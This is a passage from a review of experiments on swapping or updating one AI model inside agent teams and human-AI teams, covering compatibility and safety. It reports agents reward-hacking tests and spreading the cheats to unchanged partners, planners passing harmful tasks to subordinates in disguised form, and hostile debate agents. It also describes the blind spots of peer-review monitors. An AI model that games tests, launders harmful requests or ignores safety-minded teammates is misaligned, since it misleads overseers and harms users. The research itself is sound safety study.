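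Suppose the old planner uses the agreed wording for 99.9% of its flags and the newcomer would use it for only 10%. With λ = 4, the blend uses it for 99.4%, which would preserve the convention almost perfectly, and the KL divergence from the old planner is about 0.006. In theory, SAT applies its limit in every situation, so a large change on a few dangerous tasks would exceed the limit even if the average change were small. The software, however, checks a high percentile of the divergences it observes. If that were the 95th percentile, a large change on 2% of tasks could still pass.

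The paper's table of replacements starts with a team of three Qwen3-4B agents, which has an average score of 56.5 on two sets of exam problems and a set of detective puzzles. Replacing two of the agents with Qwen3-8B raised the score by 10.4 points, and replacing all three raised it by 13.9. Replacing one with Gemma-3-12B added 3.2. But replacing one with Llama 3.1-8B, which is twice the size of the agent it replaced, lowered the score from 56.5 to 55.9. (The paper's text gives 55.2 and 54.6 for the same swap, so the loss is the same but the levels differ.)

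The simplest explanation for the small loss with Llama is that Llama 3.1-8B is less suited to these tasks than Qwen3-4B, despite being larger. A mismatch between Llama and its teammates is probably not the cause, because the same combination of models trained together from scratch scored 55.5, slightly worse than the team that received Llama as a replacement. "Stronger" in the guarantee therefore has to mean stronger in this team and on these tasks, which the developer may not know before trying the model.

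Another comparison does suggest that mismatched habits can lower a team's score. Three Qwen3-4B agents averaged 50.7 on a slightly wider set of tests. Replacing one of them with Qwen3-8B before training raised the average to 52.1. But when the two 4B agents wrote out extended reasoning and the 8B agent did not, the average was 47.3, below that of the all-4B team. This agrees with TeamTR's finding that reasoning tags alone could lower scores by several points.

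All the replacement scores were measured after further training with SAT, so the table doesn't show how the teams performed immediately after the swap. The tables and text are also inconsistent about which models produced some of the main results. The ten-point gains are too large for such errors to explain, but a difference of 0.6 points is weak evidence.

### Inheriting a predecessor's work history

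A new model can pick up its predecessor's habits without any training. Agents that work on long jobs often keep a record of earlier sessions, and when the developer replaces the model, the new one continues from the old one's record. In *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this with shopping, travel planning and web search tasks in which later steps depend on earlier ones. They replaced the model once, about a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, and left the rest of the software unchanged. They compared the new model's success on the remaining steps with its success when it had done the whole job itself.

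Weaker models generally did better after inheriting a stronger model's history, and stronger models did worse after inheriting a weaker one's. The larger the difference in ability, the larger the effect, with a correlation of 0.93. When Qwen3.5-4B took over shopping tasks from Qwen3.5-27B, its success rate rose by about 35 percentage points. Part of this could come from better purchases earlier in the job. Among runs with the same pattern of earlier successes and failures, the effect was smaller, but the correlation was still 0.91.

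To see whether habits had moved from one model to the other, Choi and colleagues counted features such as the length of search queries and how often a model mentioned checking its work. They placed each result on a scale

shift = (after the swap − newcomer's usual level) / (predecessor's level − newcomer's usual level)

where 0 means that the newcomer kept its own habit and 1 means that it matched its predecessor. In an invented case, if a newcomer usually writes queries of 4 words, its predecessor wrote 10, and the newcomer writes 8 after the swap, the shift is 4/6, or about 0.67.

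In the shopping tasks, Qwen3.5-27B normally mentioned budgets and verification more often than Qwen3.5-4B, but after inheriting the smaller model's history, it mentioned them almost as rarely as the smaller model did. A developer who installs a better checker and gives it the old checker's records may therefore get a model that checks as little as the old one did, even if the new model was more careful every time it was tested alone. However, the experiment counted mentions of verification and did not measure whether fewer checks caused harm.

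The researchers also edited the history before passing it on, either by removing the earlier model's reasoning while keeping its actions and results, or by replacing each session with a summary. Both edits reduced the transfer of habits, but their effect on success depended on which model replaced which. The figures below are average success rates over the three kinds of task.

| Earlier model → new model | Full history | Reasoning removed | Summaries |
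| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-4B → Qwen3.5-27B | 23.7% | 25.3% | 29.9% |
| Qwen3.5-4B → DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 38.6% | 38.2% | 43.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B → Qwen3.5-4B | 28.6% | 12.5% | 14.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash → Qwen3.5-4B | 28.2% | 15.1% | 16.9% |

Summaries helped the stronger models, but these models still did worse than when they did the whole job. Losing the full history roughly halved the weaker model's success rate, perhaps because the stronger model's reasoning contained useful facts as well as good examples. Choi and colleagues therefore propose giving a weaker model the full history, and summarising only the weaker model's sessions when a stronger one takes over. This generally worked better than the alternatives when models changed repeatedly during shopping and travel tasks.

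In an upgrade, the newcomer is usually the stronger model, and following this advice to use summaries could make it less compatible with its teammates. A summary might say that the old planner flagged a task but leave out the exact words it used, which the new planner could have learned from the full history. The developer could keep summaries for general working style and put the conventions in a separate document, as the Hanabi experiments with written conventions suggest.

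### Agents that exchange internal representations

Models that communicate in text can often understand each other even if they phrase things differently. To save time, some experimental teams skip text, and one model passes its internal numerical states to another through a small trained interface. In *LatBridge*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) first tested how such a connection is affected when the sending model changes but the receiver and interface stay the same. They used two small models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, on MATH and on ALFWorld, where an agent has to choose its next action in a simulated household.

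| Task | Receiver | Original sender | No communication | Replaced sender |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH | Qwen | 12.0% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| MATH | Llama | 5.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen | 23.6% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| ALFWorld | Llama | 19.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Replacing the sender removed almost all the benefit of communication, because the interface had learned to read the internal states of one particular model. This is the clearest failure of a frozen partner in any of these studies. Unlike the loss of a rarely used convention, it is easy to notice, since the receiver's accuracy falls to nearly zero.

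LatBridge puts a fixed third model, the Bridge, between sender and receiver. One interface connects the sender to the Bridge and another connects the Bridge to the receiver, so a developer who replaces the sender only has to change the first interface. With ten possible senders and ten possible receivers, this design needs 20 interfaces, while direct connections need up to 100. A missing interface still has to be trained, but all three models stay frozen during training.

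With matching interfaces, accuracy across eight combinations of small models averaged 14.8% on MATH and 27.3% on ALFWorld, which is low but well above the accuracy with broken connections. A faster mode builds the receiver's input from the task prompt alone, without the sender's states, and its average accuracy was the same or higher, so it is unclear how much of the basic mode's success comes from what the sender communicates.

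### Detecting a silent switch to a weaker model

All these experiments assume the developer knows about the replacement. When a hosted model changes without notice, the agent keeps its name and still answers in the right format. *MeshHeal* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that stay responsive while their work gets persistently worse, which engineers call a gray failure. A change in the underlying model is one possible cause, along with broken tools and outdated memory. An ordinary check that the agent is still running would not detect a gray failure.

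The researchers created such failures by switching an agent to a weaker model while keeping its name and declared abilities the same. They chose this over instructing a strong model to act as if it lacked an ability because, in tests with five models, such instructions did not reliably stop the models from solving the tasks, which would have hidden the failures.

MeshHeal has no central controller. Each agent's neighbours review its work before anyone uses it:

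1. A neighbour with the relevant ability scores the output three times on a scale from 0 to 1. The system takes the median, so one odd score has little effect.
2. If the median is 0.40 or lower, or the three scores disagree strongly, two reviewers score the output separately, exchange explanations and score it again.
3. If their average is still 0.40 or lower, the reviewers write a corrected answer to use instead.

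The threshold for disagreement is a standard deviation of 0.55. Three scores between 0 and 1 reach it only if they are almost as far apart as possible, for example 0, 1 and 1, so low scores probably cause most second reviews.

Good models also make mistakes, so one bad answer doesn't show that somebody has changed the model. The system therefore compares each agent's scores over many tasks with those of healthy neighbours on similar work. An agent that keeps falling short is first "watched", meaning two reviewers check everything it produces. If the shortfall continues, the other agents stop sending it ordinary tasks. They still give it occasional test tasks, so it can return if its work improves, for example because its provider has restored the better model.

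When some agents were degraded, MeshHeal was 83.9% accurate on three sets of reasoning, maths and knowledge questions, compared with 80.7% for the best competing method. It used about 51,000 tokens per task, while that method used 115,000. In sparsely connected networks of up to 576 agents, it isolated every degraded agent.

The method could miss two kinds of change that matter for mixed-version teams. The first is a provider switching the model behind every agent at once, because all the scores may fall together and a comparison between neighbours may show nothing unusual. The second is an upgrade that improves an agent's work but breaks a convention other agents rely on. A reviewer asked whether the new planner correctly identified dangerous tasks would score it higher than the old one, even though the old checker recognises only 70% of the new planner's flags. To detect this, the developer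 would have to send those flags to the old checker and count how many it recognises.

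## Experiments on whether safe behaviour survives a change of teammate

The studies that replaced one model in a working team counted how many problems the team solved. Other experiments, nearly all from 2026, measured harmful behaviour, such as carrying out a dangerous request or cheating on a test. If an agent behaves worse when only its partner has changed, its safety record with the old partner is weak evidence about the new team.

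### A different planner, the same agent below it

*Delegated Misalignment* (Ying, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 49 hazardous tasks, such as writing a tool for a network attack. Each model first received the tasks directly. In a second test, a "principal" agent received each task and could refuse it, pass it on or reword it. A subordinate agent saw only the principal's instruction. Another model judged how much of the harmful task the subordinate had carried out.

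GPT-5 fully carried out 11 of the 49 tasks when asked directly, and 18 (36.7%) as the subordinate of a second copy of GPT-5. Ying and colleagues report that it carried out 30 (61.2%) under "a more permissive principal". That would be a direct example of an unchanged agent doing more harm because of its partner, but they don't name the permissive principal, give a table for this pairing or say whether the other conditions matched. With so few tasks, the 95% confidence intervals are also wide, at about 25% to 51% under the GPT-5 principal and 47% to 74% under the permissive one. The interval for the difference is about 5 to 44 percentage points if the two sets of results are treated as independent.

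In one of the same study's better-documented tests, the researchers warned the principal that it would be fully responsible for whatever the subordinate did, and left the subordinate unchanged. With DeepSeek-V3.2 in both roles, the number of tasks fully carried out fell from 38 to 11. With GPT-5 in both roles, it rose from 18 to 26. After the warning, the GPT-5 principal refused less often and passed on more tasks in a form that looked harmless. The improvement for DeepSeek is far too large to be chance, but the rise for GPT-5 could be chance, since its interval runs from about −3 to +36 points. Even so, developers can't assume that adding a safety instruction to one agent will make the whole team safer.

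Putting safety instructions in the subordinate's prompt did much less. DeepSeek's total fell from 38 to 33, and GPT-5's went from 18 to 19.

Cautious agents did protect some teams. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fully complied with 10 of the 49 tasks when asked directly, but two copies working together fully carried out only 2. The principal refused 35 tasks and the subordinate refused 12 of the other 14. When the researchers gave the subordinate simulated tools, the principal refused only 16 tasks, but the subordinate refused 32 of the remaining 33. The model was the same in both tests, but the subordinate's caution mattered much more in the second. A developer who looked only at the first test might think it safe to replace the subordinate with a less cautious model.

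In *Operational Reframing and Approval-Framed Delegation in Multi-Agent LLM Safety*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) name the planners they paired with each executor, the agent that carries out the planner's steps. They wrote 30 harmful requests both plainly and as routine office work, then ran each three times. The table shows how much harmful compliance changed when the reworded request went through a planner, compared with sending the plain request straight to the executor.

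| Executor | Claude Haiku 4.5 as planner | Executor's own model as planner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 points | +17.2 points |
| DeepSeek-Chat | +21 points | +41.1 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +30 points | +65.6 points |

All three executors were less safe when the planner was their own model than when it was Claude. The Gemini executor's harmful compliance rate was 75.6% with a Gemini planner and 38.9% with a Claude planner. This is better evidence that an executor's safety depends on its partner, though the models are old and small.

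The Claude planner protected the executor, GPT-4o-mini, mainly by refusing. The executor complied with 6.3% of requests when the planner refused and 78.6% when the planner wrote out steps. Some of that gap must come from differences between the requests, because the planner probably refused the ones that looked most harmful. Still, the executor added little caution of its own, so replacing the planner with one that refuses less would leave the team exposed to harmful requests.

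A change to the executor's prompt reduced this dependence. Liu and colleagues replaced the statement that the planner had "validated and approved" the task with an instruction to evaluate the task independently. Compliance fell from 60% to 13.3% for GPT-4o-mini and from 60% to 23.3% for DeepSeek. A developer could make this change before updating a planner. The exact rates are uncertain, because the compliance rates from the model used as judge were 13 to 28 points higher than those from two other judges.

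### Retraining one agent and watching its partners

Most of these experiments change the planner's model or its instructions. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) come closer to an actual update by retraining one agent and leaving the others unchanged. They study reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a flaw in the grading to get a passing score. They first trained the agents, based on Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and Gemma-3-12B, on documents about the software that tests the agents' programs. They then gave the agents hard programming problems and rewarded them for passing tests that a program could fool, and the agents learned to fool the tests.

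Hu and colleagues then gave 14 unchanged models some of the retrained agents' passing programs as references for different problems. The figures below are the share of these models' own programs that cheated after the models saw five references.

| Unchanged model | References from retrained Qwen | References from retrained Gemma |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 73.6% | 15.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.0% | 28.0% |
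| Qwen3-235B | 25.2% | 12.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.7% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 0.0% | 1.0% |

Programs from agents that had only read the documents, or only done the practice, led to almost no cheating. The second stage of training therefore turned a harmless partner into one that made some unchanged agents cheat in most of their programs. This is the clearest evidence here that updating one agent can make others less safe. However, the researchers set out to produce cheating, so the result doesn't show how often an ordinary update would do the same.

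The last row matters for testing because the retrained Qwen agent is based on Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, and the ordinary version of that model never copied its cheats in this test. Hu and colleagues point out that a low rate may mean a model can't recognise or carry out the trick, or that it is unwilling to. A developer who tested the retrained agent only alongside the original model would not have seen the cheating spread, while a more capable partner such as Opus 4.7 cheated most of the time.

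Restoring the old agent may not end the problem. A further test used chains of unchanged coders, in which each coder learned from the previous one's programs and only the first saw the retrained agent's work. On hard problems, cheating persisted in several chains after the retrained agent was gone. Cheating increased with Gemini 3.1 Pro and one kind of cheat, and the code came with increasingly persuasive justifications. On the full set of problems, honest solutions generally diluted the cheats. A developer who withdraws a faulty update also needs to remove the work it produced.

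The retrained agent can also gain influence. Hu and colleagues found that even an agent that never cheats may favour a cheating agent when assigning work, because the cheater's programs appear to pass.

### How one cheat changes a team

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), the change is even smaller, because nobody retrains any agent and the unchanged agents just see a teammate's cheat. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct program fails. The instructions forbade bypassing the tests and told agents to report any task they could not complete. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote code just to get past the faulty test.

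Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, agents could open a file of their teammates' earlier programs, which an automatic check had labelled "accepted" or "rejected". Among agents whose file contained an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose file contained only honest work. A single accepted cheat was often enough to make agents cheat. With GPT-4.1, it raised the rate from 9% to 86%.

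Part of the effect comes from the label, which agents seem to treat as permission. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. But the cheat also shows agents a method that works, which remains useful even if someone rejects the cheat. When an AI reviewer assigned the labels, it rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw the cheats still cheated. Catching a bad program is therefore not enough if other agents can still read it. Vaid did not test whether deleting the program from the file would stop the spread.

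Timing also affects how well a warning works. In one experiment with unlabelled programs, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing one cheater. A warning from an honest teammate cut this to 12, and a second warning cut it to 2. In another experiment, 20% of agents cheated after a warning if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if a label in the file marked it as accepted. An honest agent that notices a new partner's cheat has to warn its teammates before the automatic check approves it.

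Vaid tested how far cheating could spread from one agent in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. When honest agents gave no warnings, the share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

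Replacing an agent that has seen a cheat seems to help. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem later in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes from the first, it cheated 39% of the time if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if it had not. But the fresh agents also started with an empty file of teammates' work, and a newcomer that inherits the old file would see the cheat.

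Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's tests, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. Every OpenAI model Vaid tested was more likely to cheat after seeing one. Hu and colleagues found nearly the reverse, with GPT-5.5 almost never copying cheats and Claude Opus 4.7 copying them often. The two studies used different model versions and tricks, so their results may not conflict, but a model that resists one kind of bad partner may not resist another. Vaid also used a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna, for 14 of the 17 experiments and planted the first cheat in most of them. The experiments are therefore much better evidence about what happens after a cheat appears than about how often an update would introduce one.

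### Hostile and weaker replacements

Experiments with deliberately hostile agents show how much one member can affect the rest of a team, although an update can also go wrong unintentionally. Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, had three agents answer maths problems, read one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds. They compared a panel of three Llama-3.1-70B agents with panels in which gpt-oss-120b replaced one of them. The replacement either answered honestly or had instructions to argue for a wrong answer.

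Nilayam and colleagues mainly measure the share of changed answers that ended up wrong. This share was 89% in the all-Llama panel, 35% with the honest newcomer and 90% with the hostile one. By this measure, the panel with the hostile agent did almost no worse than the original, and they describe the agent's damage mainly as losing what an honest newcomer would have added.

That understates the harm, because the measure ignores how often agents change their answers. In the first round of revision, honest agents changed 12.3% of their answers in the all-Llama panel but 44.2% with the hostile newcomer. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of all answers that agents changed to something wrong:

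0.123 × 0.891 ≈ 11% in the all-Llama panel

0.442 × 0.900 ≈ 40% with the hostile newcomer

By the last round, the honest agents' accuracy was 42% in the original panel and 22% with the hostile newcomer. The Llama agents themselves had not changed, so one new partner roughly halved their accuracy. (The figure for the panel with the honest newcomer was 71%, but this probably includes gpt-oss-120b's own answers, so it says less about the Llama agents.)

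An honest replacement may also protect a panel that already has a hostile member. With one hostile Llama agent, the honest agents lost 31% of the problems they had all answered correctly at first. Replacing one of the two honest Llama agents with gpt-oss-120b reduced the loss to 6%. Some of this improvement must come from gpt-oss-120b keeping its own correct answers, since it was one of the two honest agents scored.

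Results for harmful requests are similar. In *Train Locally, Learn Together*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) built teams from copies of Qwen3-8B, then replaced one copy with an unaligned model, which lacks the usual safety training. On one set of harmful requests, the aligned model alone responded harmfully to 59.1%. A chain of four aligned copies did so for 81.7%, and a team of three analysts and a final writer for 86.7%. Replacing one agent with the unaligned model raised the rates further.

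The increase in harm depended on the replacement's position. In the chain, harm rose most when the unaligned model came first, even though three aligned agents handled the request after it and the last of them wrote the answer. In the other team, harm rose most when the unaligned model was the final writer, but it wrote the answer itself, so we can learn little about its partners from that result.

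Chen and colleagues also trained the agents' shared model on the roles and messages of the whole team. This cut the rate of harmful responses by up to 26.4% in teams with an unaligned member. Agents can therefore learn some resistance to a bad partner, but only if developers train them before the partners are frozen.

Replacing an assistant with a cheaper, weaker model can make an unchanged supervisor less reliable, even if the new assistant is not hostile. In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) planted forged records in a set of files and asked a strong agent, Claude Opus 5, questions about them. Opus 5 almost never accepted the more detectable forgeries as genuine when it searched the files itself or when a second copy of Opus 5 searched for it. When the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 did the searching, Opus 5 accepted them far more often, in the worst case in about two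 fifths of runs. Haiku's reports often left out the signs that a record was forged, and in that set-up Opus 5 could not open the files to check.

### Whether a safety role outlasts its holder

If partners can affect safety this much, a team might need a member responsible for the safety of the whole. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested that idea with teams of one manager and eight coders. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating everyone would exceed the budget, and missing a case would be fatal. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases the program caught.

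Teams generally caught fewer cases than a single agent using the same model, and a newer model doesn't reliably make a safer team. The gap was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, about 35 for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and at most about 5 for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.1. But in a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Coders kept to their own modules, so fewer teams ran the finished program on real data, and those that found a problem were less likely to fix it. The gap averaged 24 points across models and shrank to 4 after the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it. This is a statistical association, because the researchers did not assign those behaviours at random.

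The manager could help by naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, or by writing a safety specification for everyone to read. In the sepsis task, naming a lead raised the average score by 26 points, writing a specification raised it by 15, and doing both raised it by 32. Asking agents to review one another's work did not reliably help.

Srinivasan and colleagues ran every team on a single model, so they have no direct evidence on whether these remedies would survive an update of the agent that holds the role. The instructions and the specification would stay in place if someone replaced the model, but a new model might not follow them as well. In the sepsis task, the safety lead was effective on three of the five models and uneven on Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.1. A team upgraded from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 could therefore lose some of the protection even if it kept its safety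 lead.

The combination is more likely to work. It brought teams close to the single-agent score on every model in the sepsis task, and on every model except Opus 4.6 in the news task. A specification also has the advantage that the old manager's text can stay in place when the manager is replaced. If the new manager writes its own, the developer should compare the two. The developer needs to retest the safety lead whenever its model changes, and probably when its partners' models change too.

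Teammates can limit the effect of an agent's safe behaviour by ignoring it. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), some agents in a simulated consultancy raised ethical concerns about a client's project. Other agents ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. If a developer upgrades one agent to a more cautious model, its teammates on older models might exclude it in the same way, and the upgrade would have little effect. Giving a safety lead authority to change the work directly should help, because it wouldn't need its colleagues to answer.

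Shen and colleagues also put agents with ordinary instructions in teams with agents told to ignore ethics. Teams with a larger share of ordinary agents produced more ethical proposals on average. This suggests that upgrading some members of a team may bring part of the benefit of upgrading them all, although these agents differed in instructions, not version.

### Successive versions in one team

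Researchers compare successive versions of a model for safety, but usually one agent at a time. In *V³AST-Bench* (2026), newer coding agents were mostly harder to compromise. In 227 matched combinations of task and software, Claude Opus 4.8 resisted every attack while Opus 4.6 failed at least once. The reverse happened in only 7. Some newer models did worse in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), which compares old and new models from nine product families in 40 scenarios. The rate of violations rose by 22.8 percentage points for Grok and 14.9 for GPT.

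Shen and colleagues compared teams made up entirely of Claude Opus 4.1 agents with teams made up entirely of Opus 4.5 agents. The Opus 4.5 teams were more ethical in all three settings, by about 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1 in the consultancy, 0.21 in news recommendation and 0.17 in sepsis treatment. With Opus 4.5, the gap between teams and single agents almost disappeared in the consultancy and sepsis tasks but stayed the same in news recommendation. The researchers did not test mixed teams, with an Opus 4.5 manager and Opus 4.1 specialists or the other way round.

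No published study appears to have measured harm in all four pairings of two successive versions of one model. Xie and colleagues put a Qwen3 agent among Qwen2.5 partners, but they measured exam scores. Liu and colleagues varied the planner but did not test all 16 combinations of their four planners and four executors, and the models came from different companies.

The closest experiment is by Hu and colleagues, who tested a Qwen agent before and after a stage of training, with unchanged partners that included Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 5. Opus 4.7 copied the retrained agent's cheats far more often than Opus 5 did, so the harm from the same update depended heavily on which Claude version the agent worked with. But the agents all had the same job and had not worked together before, so they had no shared safety convention that the update could break.

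## Experiments in which a person's AI partner is updated

People who work with an AI system learn when to trust it and, like frozen partners, keep those habits when a developer updates the system. Experiments on people also fill a gap left by the studies of cheating coding agents, because the participants learn how the old version behaves before they work with the new one.

### An update halfway through a game

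Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, hired online workers to label boxes as defective or not defective. An AI called Marvin recommended a label for each box. A worker who accepted the recommendation earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. The worker could instead have the answer computed, which was always correct but earned nothing. The researchers set the true labels at random, so workers couldn't learn to recognise a defective box, only where Marvin went wrong, for example on boxes that were both blue and square.

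Marvin, the AI partner, was right 80% of the time at first, so a worker who accepted every recommendation would earn nothing on average. The game lasted 150 rounds, and at round 75 the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. For one group of workers, it still erred on the same kind of box. For another, it erred only on some boxes of that kind, such as small blue squares. For the third, it began to make mistakes on boxes it used to get right.

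Workers in the third group later did worse than workers whose Marvin stayed at 80%. The update that added no new errors improved the team's results. After a disruptive update, performance fell and then levelled off as workers learned where the new errors were.

### The compatibility score

Bansal and colleagues measure this kind of disruption with a compatibility score:

C = (cases that both versions get right) / (cases that the old version got right)

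The table compares two possible updates to Marvin, both 85% accurate, over 100 boxes. It assumes that the old Marvin gets 80 of the boxes right, and that the worker has learned exactly which 80 to trust and keeps the same habits after the update. The earnings are calculated from the game's payments, not measured in the experiment.

| | Old version | New version, all 15 errors new | New version, no new errors |
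| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cases right | 80 | 85 | 85 |
| Old right answers kept | – | 65 | 80 |
| Compatibility score | – | 81% | 100% |
| Wrong answers the worker accepts | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Worker's earnings | $3.20 | $0.20 | $3.20 |

With the less compatible update, the worker accepts 15 wrong answers and needlessly double-checks 20 right ones. A worker who had learned nothing and accepted every answer would earn $1.00, five times as much as this worker. The more compatible update is harmless from the start, and the worker earns another 20 cents after learning to trust the five extra boxes.

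A score of 81% is the lowest possible with these accuracies, though it may not look poor. A new version that makes 15 errors can get wrong at most 15 of the 80 cases that the old version got right. The general formula for the lowest possible score is (old accuracy + new accuracy − 1) / old accuracy, or zero if that is negative. A developer should compare the score with this minimum as well as with 100%.

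The score counts every answer the old version got right, whether or not anybody relied on it. Bansal and colleagues call an update globally compatible if it keeps all of these answers, and locally compatible with one user if it keeps the ones that user trusted. Local compatibility is easier to achieve, and it is enough for a developer who has only one partner to protect and knows what that partner relies on.

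### Retraining with a penalty for new errors

Ordinary training does not account for which cases the old version got right. Bansal and colleagues tested how this affects compatibility by training one model on 200 examples and its successor on 5,000, for each of three high-stakes predictions. They measured accuracy by the area under the ROC curve. For loan defaults, for example, this is the chance that the model gives a higher risk score to a random person who later defaults than to a random person who does not.

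| Prediction | Type of model | Old ROC area | New ROC area | Compatibility score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reoffending | Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.72 | 72% |
| Loan default | Logistic regression | 0.72 | 0.77 | 66% |
| Death in hospital | Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.77 | 40% |
| Reoffending | Neural network | 0.59 | 0.73 | 53% |
| Loan default | Neural network | 0.70 | 0.80 | 63% |
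| Death in hospital | Neural network | 0.71 | 0.84 | 76% |

The 40% score is surprisingly low. A new model with that score could get more cases right than the old one only if the old one was right less than 62.5% of the time. This is possible, since the ROC area measures ranking, not the share of right answers. But the paper also states that the score is 0 when all errors are new, which doesn't follow from its formula. In the box example, all 15 errors are new and the score is 81%. The lowest figures may therefore be less reliable than the general finding that a better model can get many cases wrong that the old one got right.

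The remedy adds a penalty to the training loss, the number that training tries to make small:

new loss = L + λ · D

L is the usual loss for a case. D equals L if the old version got the case right and is 0 otherwise. With λ = 4, a mistake on a case the old version got right counts five times as much as the same mistake elsewhere.

On all three datasets, raising λ made the new model more compatible with little loss of accuracy at first, but further gains in compatibility reduced accuracy more. Training the new model to imitate the old one's probabilities worked less well because the old model was less accurate and its confidence was less reliable. Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners* (2019), an account of the same work, suggests explaining the changes to users where compatibility would reduce accuracy too much. A frozen agent may be unable to use such an explanation.

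Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020), in *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, gave extra weight to the cases that a given user tends to meet. They tested this on records from two teaching systems, with ten students from each, and measured the area under the curve of accuracy against compatibility. The average improvement over the standard penalty was 22.7% for one system and 21.3% for the other, but most students gained much less, with medians of about 10% and 4%. One student's trade-off improved by 307%, while six of the 20 students had a worse one. The method assumes that users will keep meeting the same kinds of case, which may be more realistic for a frozen checker with a fixed job than for a student.

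No students took part in this test, so it measures compatibility with their past work and not whether they did better after an update.

### Newly wrong answers from language models

A negative flip is a case that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. Some researchers report negative flips as a share of all cases, and others as a share of the cases the old version got right, which equals 1 minus the compatibility score.

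*MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024), which presents an early method from Apple, studied language models that developers adapt to a task by training a small set of extra parameters, called an adapter. When Llama 2 replaced Llama 1 in a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a text, accuracy rose only from 72.7% to 72.9%. But 10.3% of all cases flipped from right to wrong, about one in seven of those Llama 1 had answered correctly.

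MUSCLE trains a further adapter for the new model. At each token, training pulls this adapter towards the new model's probabilities if the adapter predicts the correct token, and towards the old model's if it doesn't. In the Llama test, this cut flips by about 40%, from 10.3% to 6.1% of cases, and raised accuracy to 79.5%. A more accurate model has fewer chances to flip, but errors of all kinds fell by only about 24%, so the method did more than raise accuracy.

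Making a new model more compatible with the old one helped little when the old model was poor. For example, Phi 1 solved only 3.4% of a set of school maths problems. Making its successor more compatible with it reduced flips by 2% but lowered the successor's accuracy from 30% to 27%.

Flips are still common in more recent updates. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared successive versions of small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The table shows the results on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, and on MATH, a set of math problems.

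| Update | MMLU-Pro: accuracy change (points) | MMLU-Pro: old right answers lost | MATH: accuracy change (points) | MATH: old right answers lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2 → 2.5 | +8.2 | 27.4% | +19.6 | 6.1% |
| Qwen2.5 → 3 | +2.1 | 29.3% | +7.5 | 5.2% |
| Llama 3 → 3.1 | −0.6 | 29.1% | +23.6 | 20.0% |
| Mistral 0.2 → 0.3 | +1.8 | 28.3% | +1.8 | 55.2% |
| Gemma 1.1 → 2 | +14.2 | 24.7% | +32.0 | 17.7% |

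The multiple-choice losses probably overstate how much ability the updates destroyed. The old versions got only 28% to 42% of those questions right and had to answer without working, so some of their right answers were lucky guesses. The maths results are stronger evidence of lost ability. Mistral's new version was slightly more accurate overall than the old one, but it got more than half of the questions the old one had answered correctly wrong.

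Sheng and Lu also looked for measures that could identify flips when the right answer is unknown. The new model's confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and simpler maths. KL divergence between the versions added useful information for three of the five updates on MATH and was often helpful for programming, but no measure worked everywhere. A developer therefore can't assume that the cases where an update changes a model's probabilities most are the ones the new model gets wrong.

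They then sent the 10% of cases with the worst warning signs back to the old model. In the best of three trials, this repaired 29% of the flips and raised accuracy by 1.8 points. In the other two, when they used a measure comparing the two versions, the fallback lost at least as many right answers as it recovered. The researchers chose the measures after seeing the results, so a real developer might do worse. In a team, this fallback would also expose partners to both old and new habits from what looks like one agent.

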